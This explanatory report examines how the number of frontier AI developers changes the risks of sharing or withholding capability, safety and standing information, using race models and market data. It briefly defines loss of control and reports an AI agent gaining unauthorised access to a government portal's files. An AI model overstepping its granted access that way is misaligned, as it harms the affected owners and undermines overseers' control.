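# How the number of AGI developers changes the catastrophic risks of sharing and withholding information

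## What AGI developers know and whom they might tell

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans. This definition comes from *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda that more than 100 participants from 11 countries commented on. An AGI developer is any company or project trying to build AGI, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The frontier is the set of the most capable AI systems that exist at a given time, released or not.

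People who work for AGI developers know things that outsiders do not, such as how to train a stronger model, which safeguards work and which fail, how far along their company is, and what has gone wrong inside it. Some of this knowledge could prevent a catastrophe if the right people had it, and some could help cause one. Whether sharing it lowers or raises the risk depends partly on the number of developers, because every other developer could receive the information and is also a competitor who may react to it.

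### The catastrophes at issue

Loss of control means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend and nobody can stop or correct it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of competing AI companies built around this danger. The model assumes that the danger rises with capability, because a more capable system is more likely to have unintended goals and better able to escape.

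Mass-casualty misuse means using AI to kill on a large scale, for example with a biological or chemical weapon. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) describe how the cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 people and injured 5,800 in a chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. They fear that AI could help such a group obtain far deadlier weapons, including engineered pathogens that spread from person to person.

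An irreversible seizure of power is one in which a government, a company or a small group uses AI to take control of a society and no one can later remove them from power. Hendrycks and colleagues point to censorship and mass surveillance as the likely means. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) counts new and permanent forms of totalitarianism among the gravest risks that technology may bring.

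*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) uses "extreme" only for harm on the order of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable disruption to the political order.

A step that lowers one of these risks can raise another. If a single firm keeps a very powerful model to itself, terrorists cannot download it, but no one else is powerful enough to keep the firm in check.

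### Four kinds of information

What a developer knows falls roughly under four headings:

- Capability knowledge helps someone build a more powerful system. It includes algorithms, training methods, research findings and a model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that a computer needs in order to run the model.
- Safety knowledge helps someone make a system less dangerous. It includes alignment methods (ways to make a model act as its makers intend), tests, safeguards and an understanding of how these fail.
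- Standing information concerns the developers themselves: how capable each one is and how fast it is moving. Nobody can build anything with it.
- Warnings are news of a particular danger, such as an incident, a vulnerability or a sign that a model has acquired a dangerous capability. Most of them lose value with delay.

Competitors have the clearest common interest in sharing safety knowledge. *The Singapore Consensus* compares AI companies with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but cooperate on aviation safety, and argues that an AI accident would hurt everyone. Its successor, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), repeats the point but makes an exception for sensitive intellectual property. That exception may be large, because explaining how a safeguard works can reveal how the company trained the model.

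Standing information can change what rivals do even when it reveals no technique. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) want companies to report, among other things, what share of their computing goes to models in internal use. They concede that if a company publicly shows a large shift of computing towards internal work, competitors may feel they have to speed up their own research.

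Many items belong under more than one heading. A test of whether a model can help design a weapon, for example, is safety knowledge, because a developer needs it to judge whether the model is fit for release. Shevlane and colleagues point out that the same material can help produce the capability. Anyone who has the test questions can train another model on them. The methods testers use to draw out a hidden ability, such as special prompts or extra training on selected examples, could also help someone who wants to use that ability. A strong score also gives rivals standing information, because a model that does well on dangerous tasks is often strong in general.

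Hendrycks and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which researchers took an AI system for designing medicines, which penalised toxic molecules, and changed it to reward toxicity. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons, including the nerve agent VX. Warning everyone who runs such a system about this experiment also means telling them, in outline, how to repeat it.

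Developers can sometimes share part of what they know and withhold the rest. Shevlane and colleagues sketch a policy under which a developer would tell the others when a model crosses a threshold of dangerous capability, but withhold further details until release. The threshold would be set high enough that the disclosure gives away little detail.

### Whom a developer might tell

Publication shares information most widely and is the hardest choice to reverse, because it reaches rivals, governments and criminals at the same time. The extreme case is open weights, where a developer releases a model's trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run and alter it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* warns that the risks of such a model spread internationally and irreversibly, and that users can remove its safeguards fairly easily. Published material can also reach AI models. Shevlane and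 colleagues observe that test questions on the internet can end up in the training data of later models, which may then pass the test without being any safer.

Rival developers have the computers and staff to apply technical details immediately, so they are the most useful audience for a safety method and the most likely to use a capability finding to advance the state of the art.

A regulator is a public body with legal powers over developers. An evaluator is an outside group that tests models, such as the research organisation METR or Britain's AI Security Institute. Both can receive details in confidence. Charnock and colleagues recommend short summaries for the public and fuller material for regulators and trusted third parties. They cite a case where sharing in confidence worked. Anthropic and OpenAI gave government testers in Britain and the United States access to non-public versions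 of their safeguards, the testers found ways round them, and the companies then strengthened the safeguards.

A developer's promise to inform a government can be loosely worded. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company as saying it will "aim to share relevant information" with the authorities if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, and "may also consider" telling other organisations. The reviewers gave this commitment half marks and asked for more precision.

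Thieves may get information that a developer never chose to share. Hendrycks and colleagues list theft and accidental leaks among the ways an AI system could get out of its developer's hands. Every copy that a regulator or a rival holds is one more copy to steal, so telling even a single trusted party slightly raises the chance that the information reaches everyone.

### The hazards of sharing and of withholding

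Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) applies the term to what developers know about one another's capabilities.

Bostrom's typology distinguishes a data hazard, where the harm comes from specific details such as the genome of a lethal pathogen, from an idea hazard, where the general idea is enough for a capable person to work out the rest. A model's weights are a data hazard, while the news that a training method works is an idea hazard, against which secrecy about the details gives limited protection. The typology also includes an attention hazard, where discussing a weakness that is already public, or clumsily trying to hide it, can direct an attacker towards it.

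Companies also face what Bostrom calls a competitiveness hazard, the risk that information will strengthen a competitor and weaken their own position. Such a loss harms the company but not necessarily anyone else. A developer that keeps a finding secret may be protecting the public or its profits, and outsiders cannot readily tell which. Bostrom remarks that policies to restrict information have often served special interests.

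Withholding information is also dangerous, and he thinks ignorance is often more dangerous than knowledge. If one developer hides a failure, another may repeat it. Governments also have to make rules with little evidence, and company secrecy makes them wait longer for more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, on which more than 100 independent experts advised, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

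Developers can be slow to warn those affected by an incident, as OpenAI was in 2026. In June an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision, gained unauthorised access to files on an Australian government portal for health statistics. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*, OpenAI identified the breach in August, while reviewing its systems after a separate incident in July. It told the Australian government on 10 September, by e-mail to a public mailbox. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, admitted that it should have been a lot faster. He also said that timing is difficult in practice because some recipients want a deep analysis first and others want to hear as soon as the company knows.

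On 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a small international pilot for reporting AI incidents. He said the lessons of a serious incident should not stay within one country or company, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. He noted that information about the safety of frontier models currently comes from their developers, although governments and businesses that use the models also run into failures and near misses.

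### One developer, a few, or many

In a monopoly, a single developer works at the frontier. An oligopoly has a few developers, each large enough that its moves change the others' plans. A fragmented field has many, none with a large share or a long lead. These categories depend on the developers' relative progress as well as their number, so five companies are closer to a monopoly when one is two years ahead than when all are level.

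Whom a developer might tell depends on the structure of the market. A monopolist has no rivals to inform or alarm, though it still has to consider the public, regulators and thieves. In an oligopoly, a developer can tell its rivals something in confidence because it knows who they all are. In a fragmented field, a developer has so many rivals that telling them all is close to publishing.

### Safety against speed

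Caution takes time and resources. Gan starts with computing power, which a developer must divide between serving customers, making its models more capable and making them safer. In the paper's illustrative scenario, a developer at full speed puts half of its computing into capability research and 5 per cent into safety research. If it slows down, it reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it is exposed for longer to the dangers of the models it already has. Competition encourages developers to move faster. The first to arrive takes a larger share of the commercial rewards, while a catastrophe would hurt all of them, so each takes into account only part of the danger that its own speed adds.

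Economists analyse such situations using the Nash equilibrium. This is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player could gain by changing only its own choice.

Suppose that two developers each decide whether to be careful or to hurry. If they choose alike, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one hurries, it always wins. A careful winner causes a catastrophe one time in ten, and a hurried winner four times in ten. Success is worth 100 to the winner, and a catastrophe leaves both with nothing. The table gives the average result, first where a rival's success is worth nothing to the loser and then where it is worth 50. (These are made-up figures, which keep the sums easy.)

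| What the developers do | Loser gets 0 | Loser gets 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 45 each | 67.5 each |
| One hurries, the other is careful | 60 for the hurried one, 0 for the careful one | 60 for the hurried one, 30 for the careful one |
| Both hurry | 30 each | 45 each |

If the loser gets nothing, each developer does better by hurrying, whatever its rival does. Hurrying gets it 60 instead of 45 against a careful rival, and 30 instead of 0 against a hurried one. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore for both to hurry. Each then gets 30, instead of the 45 it would get if both were careful, and the chance of a catastrophe is 40 per cent instead of 10. Neither developer can fix this alone, because it would get nothing if only it slowed down.

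When the loser gets 50, it is an equilibrium for both developers to be careful, because hurrying would lower a developer's payoff from 67.5 to 60. It is also an equilibrium for both to hurry, because slowing down would lower a developer's payoff from 45 to 30. Which equilibrium they reach depends on what each expects the other to do, and therefore on what each knows. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) uses a much more detailed model, in which two firms choose their speed at every moment under a shared risk of disaster. It also finds that racing and a slower pace are both equilibria at intermediate levels of risk.

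Information can also change the figures. Suppose both developers learn a safety method that cuts the risk of catastrophe from hurried work from 40 to 20 per cent but doesn't make careful work any safer. If the loser still gets 50, a developer that hurries against a careful rival now gets 80, which is more than the 67.5 from mutual care, so both will hurry. The chance of a catastrophe doubles from 10 to 20 per cent if they were careful before, but halves from 40 to 20 per cent if they were already hurrying.

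A single developer would have no rival to outrun, and with ten developers the balance of risks would change again. Whether adding or removing developers makes sharing more or less dangerous is therefore a separate question for capability knowledge, safety knowledge, information about developers' standing in the race, and warnings.

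## How concentrated frontier AI development is

Market concentration is the extent to which a few developers dominate frontier AI development. Measures of it include developers' shares of revenue, the number of developers close to the frontier, the size of the leader's lead, how long a lead lasts, and the number of companies that supply the chips. In late 2026, some of these measures suggest a narrow oligopoly and others a crowded field.

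### Shares of revenue

Economists often summarise market shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of all the firms' percentage shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopolist has 100 per cent of the market, which gives an index of 10,000. A market of *n* equal firms has an index of 10,000 divided by *n*. Squaring the market shares gives large firms extra weight, so the index rises when one firm pulls ahead, even if no firm leaves the market.

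Suppose five hypothetical developers have 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of revenue. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared shares, is 1,600 + 900 + 225 + 100 + 25 = 2,850, the same as for about three and a half equal firms. If the third and fourth developers merged, their joint 25 per cent would contribute 625 instead of 325, and the index would rise to 3,150. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

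The index would be 2,850 whether the five developers had equally advanced technology or the largest was two years ahead. It also barely counts a developer that gives its models away. If the smallest of the five published the weights of a model as good as the leader's, it would still add only 25 points, however many people ran the model.

Developers' actual shares of AI revenue are hard to establish, partly because Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising and use AI throughout their businesses. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) put Anthropic's annual recurring revenue (its current rate of sales projected over a year) above $65 billion in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that Anthropic listed on the stock market in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. These figures show that Anthropic is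 very large, but they don't measure its market share.

### Developers near the frontier

The research organisation Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table shows nine developers' best scores in the June 2026 edition. "Months behind" is the time from the day any company's model first reached that score to 16 June, calculated from Epoch AI's scores and release dates.

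| Developer | Best model | Weights | Score | Points behind | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | closed | 161.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | closed | 161.0 | 0.3 | 2 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | closed | 155.1 | 6.2 | 4 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | closed | 154.6 | 6.7 | 6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | closed | 153.2 | 8.1 | 7 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | open | 152.7 | 8.6 | 7 |
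| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | open | 151.4 | 9.9 | 7 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4-Pro | open | 149.7 | 11.6 | 10 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | closed | 148.9 | 12.4 | 10 or more |

Two developers were within two months of the frontier, three within five months and seven within seven months. Whether the field looks concentrated or crowded therefore depends on the cut-off. The leader was only 0.3 points ahead, much less than the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch AI's range for Claude Fable 5 is 158 to 169.

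The frontier looks like a monopoly when counted by country instead of by company. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

These rankings also depend on what developers choose to release. A developer that doesn't release its best model publicly can be further ahead than its public products suggest. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks without human help, but gave access only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) explain in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start.

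### How long a lead lasts

OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for 352 days, from March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models, starting with Claude 3 Opus, held the lead for a median of about seven weeks each. The longest of these leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. Epoch AI counts any increase in the score, however small, as a change of leader, and says that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

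The count of 17 changes also overstates how often the leading company changed, because the new leading model often came from the company already in the lead. When o1 took the lead in December 2024, it replaced another OpenAI model, o1-mini, and the two kept OpenAI in the lead for 194 days. In 2025, three successive OpenAI models led for 161 days, from June until Google's Gemini 3 Pro overtook them in November.

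OpenAI regained the top position in December 2025 and still held it six months later, based on the scores in the June edition. On the slightly different scores that Epoch AI published in May, Google led for two weeks in February and March. Companies have thus tended to lead for months, although a single model usually leads for weeks.

The lead moved between companies more quickly in the second half of 2026. At the beginning of September, Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs an index of AI models, ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second, followed by Meta, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), Moonshot, Z.ai and, in seventh place, Google. Google then released its Gemini 4 models, Argon and Carbon, which set the frontier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed them on many benchmarks.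 By December, thezvi's newsletter *AI #197* called OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model, though he found it less useful in some ways than its predecessors.

Which developer leads can also depend on the task. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9 per cent on a test of long programming jobs, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon at 61.2 per cent. On a test of business workflows, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 53.9 per cent to Claude Fable 5.2's 51.4 per cent.

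### How quickly open-weight models catch up

The catch-up lag of an open-weight model is the time between its release and the earlier date on which a closed model first performed as well. When progress is fast, an open-weight model can have a lag of only a few months and still be much weaker than the best closed model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives the example of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. It scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's index, which a closed model had reached 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model scored 60 when GLM-5.2 came out.

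The lag also depends on the index. On Epoch AI's scores, Gemini 3 Pro was the first model to reach GLM-5.2's level, almost seven months before GLM-5.2. That is twice GLM-5.2's lag on Artificial Analysis's index.

Averages over several models are steadier than comparisons of single models. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were three months behind on average, or about 7 points on its index. In May 2026 it put the average since January at four months, or 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. These figures are not evidence that open-weight models were closing the general gap.

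On cyber capabilities, however, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, compares the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier closed models and puts them four to seven months behind. The institute had previously found a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025.

On the institute's 70 short tasks, such as finding a vulnerability in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. The institute also let the models attack simulated computer networks. On one attack, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that had not been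 at the frontier. The "four to seven months" figure therefore slightly understates how far DeepSeek is behind.

AISI warned that its results could not predict whether open-weight models would soon match the large advances that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. In September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic judged that Z.ai's next model, the open-weight GLM-5.3, had strong capabilities of the same kind as Mythos Preview, about five months after that model was announced. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in stressing the danger of open weights, but an independent estimate from October is similar. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 where closed models had been six to seven months earlier. His figure comes from different tests, so it does not show that the gap has widened since AISI's study.

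### Chips and computing

Developers that compete fiercely may still depend on the same supplier. In the invented example above, the five developers had an HHI of 2,850. If they all bought their chips in a market where three suppliers had shares of 80, 15 and 5 per cent, the HHI for chips would be 6,650. The largest supplier could then do more to slow or favour particular developers than any of the developers could.

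Nvidia is the best-known supplier of AI chips, and several of its largest customers are trying to depend on it less. According to Shivam, in *AI in 2026*, Google had nearly 100 outside customers for its own chips by November. Microsoft's Maia 200 chip was in production by October and running some of the company's AI services. But Microsoft designed it to run finished models, so a developer still needs large numbers of other chips to train a new one.

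Google now develops frontier models, designs chips and rents computing power to other companies, so more competition in chips may leave some developers dependent on a direct rival instead of on Nvidia.

### What keeps the number of leaders small

Training a model is a fixed cost, which a developer pays once no matter how many people use the model. If training costs *F* and serving each of *q* customers costs *c*, the average cost per customer is *F*/*q* + *c*. If training cost $5 billion (an invented figure), a developer with 100 million customers would have to recover $50 from each to cover it, while one with 10 million would have to recover $500. This economy of scale allows the larger developer to charge less or spend more on its next model.

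Apple has largely stopped trying to bear this cost alone. After delays to its own AI plans, it announced in January 2026 that its future models would be based on Google's Gemini, as Shivam reports. Apple still sells AI features, but one fewer company is trying to build the most capable models itself.

Large companies also buy smaller ones. *Meta buys Conductor, the AI coding app that runs agents in parallel* (Dina, 2026) reported on 6 November that Meta was acquiring the start-up for its Superintelligence Labs. In September, Nvidia agreed to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share models and datasets. The companies expect to complete that deal in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve. Neither purchase would reduce the number of frontier developers, but the second would give Nvidia, the leading chip supplier, control of an important channel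 for distributing open-weight models.

AI itself may cause leads to grow. Hashim and colleagues describe a report suggesting that AI has dramatically accelerated Anthropic's development work, and similar but less alarming evidence from OpenAI. If the best model speeds up research most, and its developer keeps it for internal use, each advance could help that developer make the next one sooner. The rapid turnover of recent years would then be a poor guide to the future. *AGI will result from an ecosystem not a single firm* (2025) argues that the common assumption that a single firm will develop AGI is misleading, even if progress is fast.

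### What brings in more developers

Later developers can reach a level of capability with much less computation than the first developer used. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ calculations to train GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. Eight and a half months later, DeepSeek V4-Pro achieved nearly the same score with an estimated 9.7 × 10²⁴ calculations, about a seventh as many. Epoch AI calls its GPT-5 estimate speculative, so the true ratio could be quite different.

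One reason may be distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Distillation can save a follower some of the work of discovering how to produce good answers, but it may not transfer every ability equally well. Moonshot's Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin in a joint British and American test of cyberattack skills, and The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the gap.

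Open weights lower the cost of entry further, because a company can adapt a published model without training its own. They also make it harder for the leading developers to charge high prices. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at a simulated network attack would cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Cloutier and colleagues think that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the tasks, including coding, that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. A leader may therefore have only a few months to charge a high price for a new capability before a cheaper substitute arrives.

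People who leave large developers take their experience with them. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Late in 2026, Google's former chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and other former senior Google employees raised $1.2 billion for a new company, Discovery Loop. It had hired 43 people and aims to speed up scientific progress with AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*, citing the Financial Times. Discovery Loop has not yet shown that it can train a model near the frontier.

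Established companies are entering too. Amazon released an open-weight model in 2026, and Microsoft is investing in its own models. In November the start-up Thinking Machines released the weights of Inkling 2 Mini, which scored 20 on Artificial Analysis's index, far below the leading models. Entrants like this increase the number of AI developers but not the number at the frontier.

### Few leaders and many close followers

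At the end of 2026, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have recently had the leading model. Meta, SpaceXAI and several Chinese developers are some months behind. A field can therefore have few leaders and many close followers, and a change may affect one group without affecting the other. If two of the leaders merged, fewer companies could advance the frontier, but Z.ai might take just as long to catch up. If Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek stopped publishing their weights, the number of leaders would stay the same, but a new capability might remain limited to a few organizations for longer.

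## Knowing how strong one's rivals are

Learning how strong a rival is may change how carefully a developer works. Developers already know something about their rivals' strength from public tests of released models, but the newest models may still be secret. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, for example, a firm's newest capabilities become visible only after a lag.

Two formal models differ on whether a race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about everyone's capabilities. In the 2013 model, the risk of disaster is lowest when no team knows how capable anyone is, and usually highest when everyone's capabilities are public. In the 2023 model, publishing capabilities is often safer than keeping them private, because luck also affects who wins.

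### A race between several teams

Armstrong and colleagues modelled a race in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. It has four steps:

1. Each team receives a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first.
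4. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival's AI works, each losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team does not mind who wins when *e* = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

The number µ sets how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. A team that drops all its precautions adds 1 to its score. If µ is 10, that gain is a tenth of the range of capabilities and will seldom change the winner. If µ is 0.5, the least capable team possible can beat the most capable one if it takes no precautions and its rival takes them all.

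The teams' choices of safety form a Nash equilibrium, which depends on what the teams know.

### What the teams know and how safely they work

Suppose first that no team knows any capability, including its own. All the teams are then in the same position and choose the same safety, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/µ. But it might have won anyway, and in that case the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. This costs it ε/*n*. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss:

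se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en) when µ is below en, and 0 otherwise. Adding teams raises the risk because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, while the gain from cutting corners stays the same.

Now suppose that each team knows its own capability but nobody else's. A team with capability *x* wins if all the others are weaker, which has a probability of (x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹. The same comparison of gain and loss leads to

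s × e(n − 1)/(1 − s′) = x

where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. It appears because stronger teams also take more precautions. This brings the teams' scores closer together than their capabilities, so a small cut in safety overtakes more rivals. The solution is s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams cut corners, since they rarely win and have little to lose by it, while strong teams are careful. The most capable team always wins, and averaging over its possible capabilities gives the risk:

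- 1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) when µ is below en − e + 1
- (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) otherwise

Finally, suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability. The most capable team wins again, but its safety now depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team would have to reduce its own safety below s − Δ. Winning that way would be worth s − Δ at most, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team stops trying when the two are equal, at s = Δ/e. The leader therefore takes just enough risk to make overtaking it not worthwhile. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If the lead is larger than *e*, the leader can afford complete safety. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk is:

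- 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) when µ is below e
- (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) − µ/(e(n + 1)) + 1 otherwise

All these formulas require at least two teams, because they are derived by comparing winning with losing to another team. The numbers they produce for *n* = 1 are meaningless. A lone team in this race could not lose, so it would choose complete safety and never cause a disaster. This assumes that any team willing to accept the delay can achieve complete safety, which may not be true of AGI.

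### From two teams to five

The table gives the risk of disaster when enmity is at its maximum, *e* = 1.

| µ | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| 10 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 21.9% |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 9.1% | 37.6% |

At µ = 2, having five teams instead of two raises the risk whatever the teams know. At µ = 10, having five teams more than doubles the risk if capabilities are public, but lowers it if each team knows only its own capability.

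The public risk rises because the top two of five teams are more likely to be close together than two teams on their own. At µ = 10 the leader cuts corners only if its lead is less than 1. The chance of such a narrow lead is 19 per cent with two teams and 41 per cent with five.

When each team knows only its own capability, it cuts corners if that capability is below *n*, the number of teams. With two teams, a careless team can win only if both have a capability below 2, which happens 4 per cent of the time. With five teams, all five must be below 5, which happens 3 per cent of the time. The strongest of five weak teams is also likely to be near the threshold, where it takes more precautions. The average risk in races won by a careless team is 17 per cent with five teams, compared with 33 per cent with two.

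This benefit of extra teams is limited. At µ = 10 the risk is lowest with four or five teams, and with eight it is higher than with two. Five teams are safer than two only when µ is above about 7.3, where the risk with either number is no more than about 2.5 per cent. So in this model, adding developers can reduce the risk only slightly, when the race is already fairly safe, and it makes a dangerous race worse.

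The number of teams also changes how much harm disclosure does. At µ = 10, making capabilities public adds about 8 percentage points to the risk with two teams, 21 with five and 29 with ten. At µ = 2, it adds 8 points with two teams but less than one with five, because even without knowing one another's strength, five teams take nearly as many risks. Secrecy about capabilities is therefore most useful in a crowded race that depends mainly on skill.

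### When enmity is low

Publishing capabilities can be safer than keeping them private if the teams are less hostile. With two teams, µ = 1 and hostility *e* = 0.5, the risk is 56 per cent when each team knows only its own capability and 42 per cent when both capabilities are public. At *e* = 1, the risk is 67 per cent in both cases.

Lower enmity helps more in the public case because a leader that knows the size of its lead can take fewer risks. Its safety is its lead divided by the enmity (Δ/e), so halving the enmity doubles its safety, up to the maximum. In a quarter of these races the lead is over 0.5, and the leader takes no risk. A team that doesn't know its rival's strength cannot tell when it has such a lead, so even with the highest possible capability it would choose a safety of only 0.67.

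The exception depends on µ as well as enmity. If µ rises to 2 while *e* stays at 0.5, the private race is again safer, with a risk of 19 per cent against 23 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share information about their capabilities when µ and enmity are both low, and to keep it secret when either is higher. They add that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build the trust they would need to agree to be more careful. They think encouraging mergers is the most useful way to reduce the number of teams. Splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations, and the new teams would somehow have to forget one another's capabilities.

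The safest state is one in which teams don't even know their own strength. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to it, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard it would be to build AI. Developers in 2026 test their models constantly, so they know much more about their own strength, but they still don't know how far they are from AGI.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026) notes that the race is also static. Each team chooses its level of safety only once, so it can't see whether a rival has slowed down and then adjust.

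### Races that luck can decide

In the 2013 model the highest score always wins, however small the margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced this rule with one that leaves room for luck. Their race is between two states, but otherwise begins in the same way. Each state has a capability between 0 and µ and subtracts its safety to get a score *k*. The chance that state 1 wins is

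exp(m × k₁)/(exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂))

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race, or how surely a small advantage in performance wins it. At *m* = 0 each side has an even chance whatever it does. A state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 65 per cent of the time at *m* = 6 and 99 per cent of the time at *m* = 50. As *m* grows without limit, the race becomes the 2013 model with two teams.

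Higher decisiveness usually raises the risk. When decisiveness is low, cutting corners improves a state's chance of winning too little to justify the added danger. When it is very low, both states choose complete safety, whatever they know.

Disclosure has two opposing effects in this race. Two states that learn they are far apart in strength compete less, because the weaker one has little hope of catching up and the stronger one has little to fear. Two states that learn they are close cut back sharply on safety, because a small gain in performance could decide the outcome. The overall effect depends on how often each case occurs and how strongly the states react.

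Two evenly matched rivals who know they are even take fewer risks when luck plays a larger part in who wins. If luck matters little, each can win by being slightly less careful than the other, so both keep cutting safety. If luck matters more, the same small cut improves the odds only a little and soon stops being worthwhile. When each state knows only its own capability, more luck doesn't make the race safer as quickly, because a weak state can't tell whether its rival is weak too and goes on taking risks.

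Emery-Xu and colleagues simulated a race with µ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9. Public capabilities were more dangerous than private ones when *m* was above 6 and safer when below 6. This threshold is specific to the example. At these values, the 2013 formulas, which describe the limit of unlimited decisiveness, give almost exactly the same risk for both cases, about 49.5 per cent. With a larger µ, the public race would be clearly more dangerous at that limit.

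In both the 2023 model and the older one, a race in which nobody knows any side's capability is at least as safe as one in which each side knows only its own. The two models differ on the effect of moving from private to public knowledge, as happens when a developer announces how strong its AI systems are.

### Examples from military technology

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the harm of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The United States could not check this, and its air force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the country rushed to catch up. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

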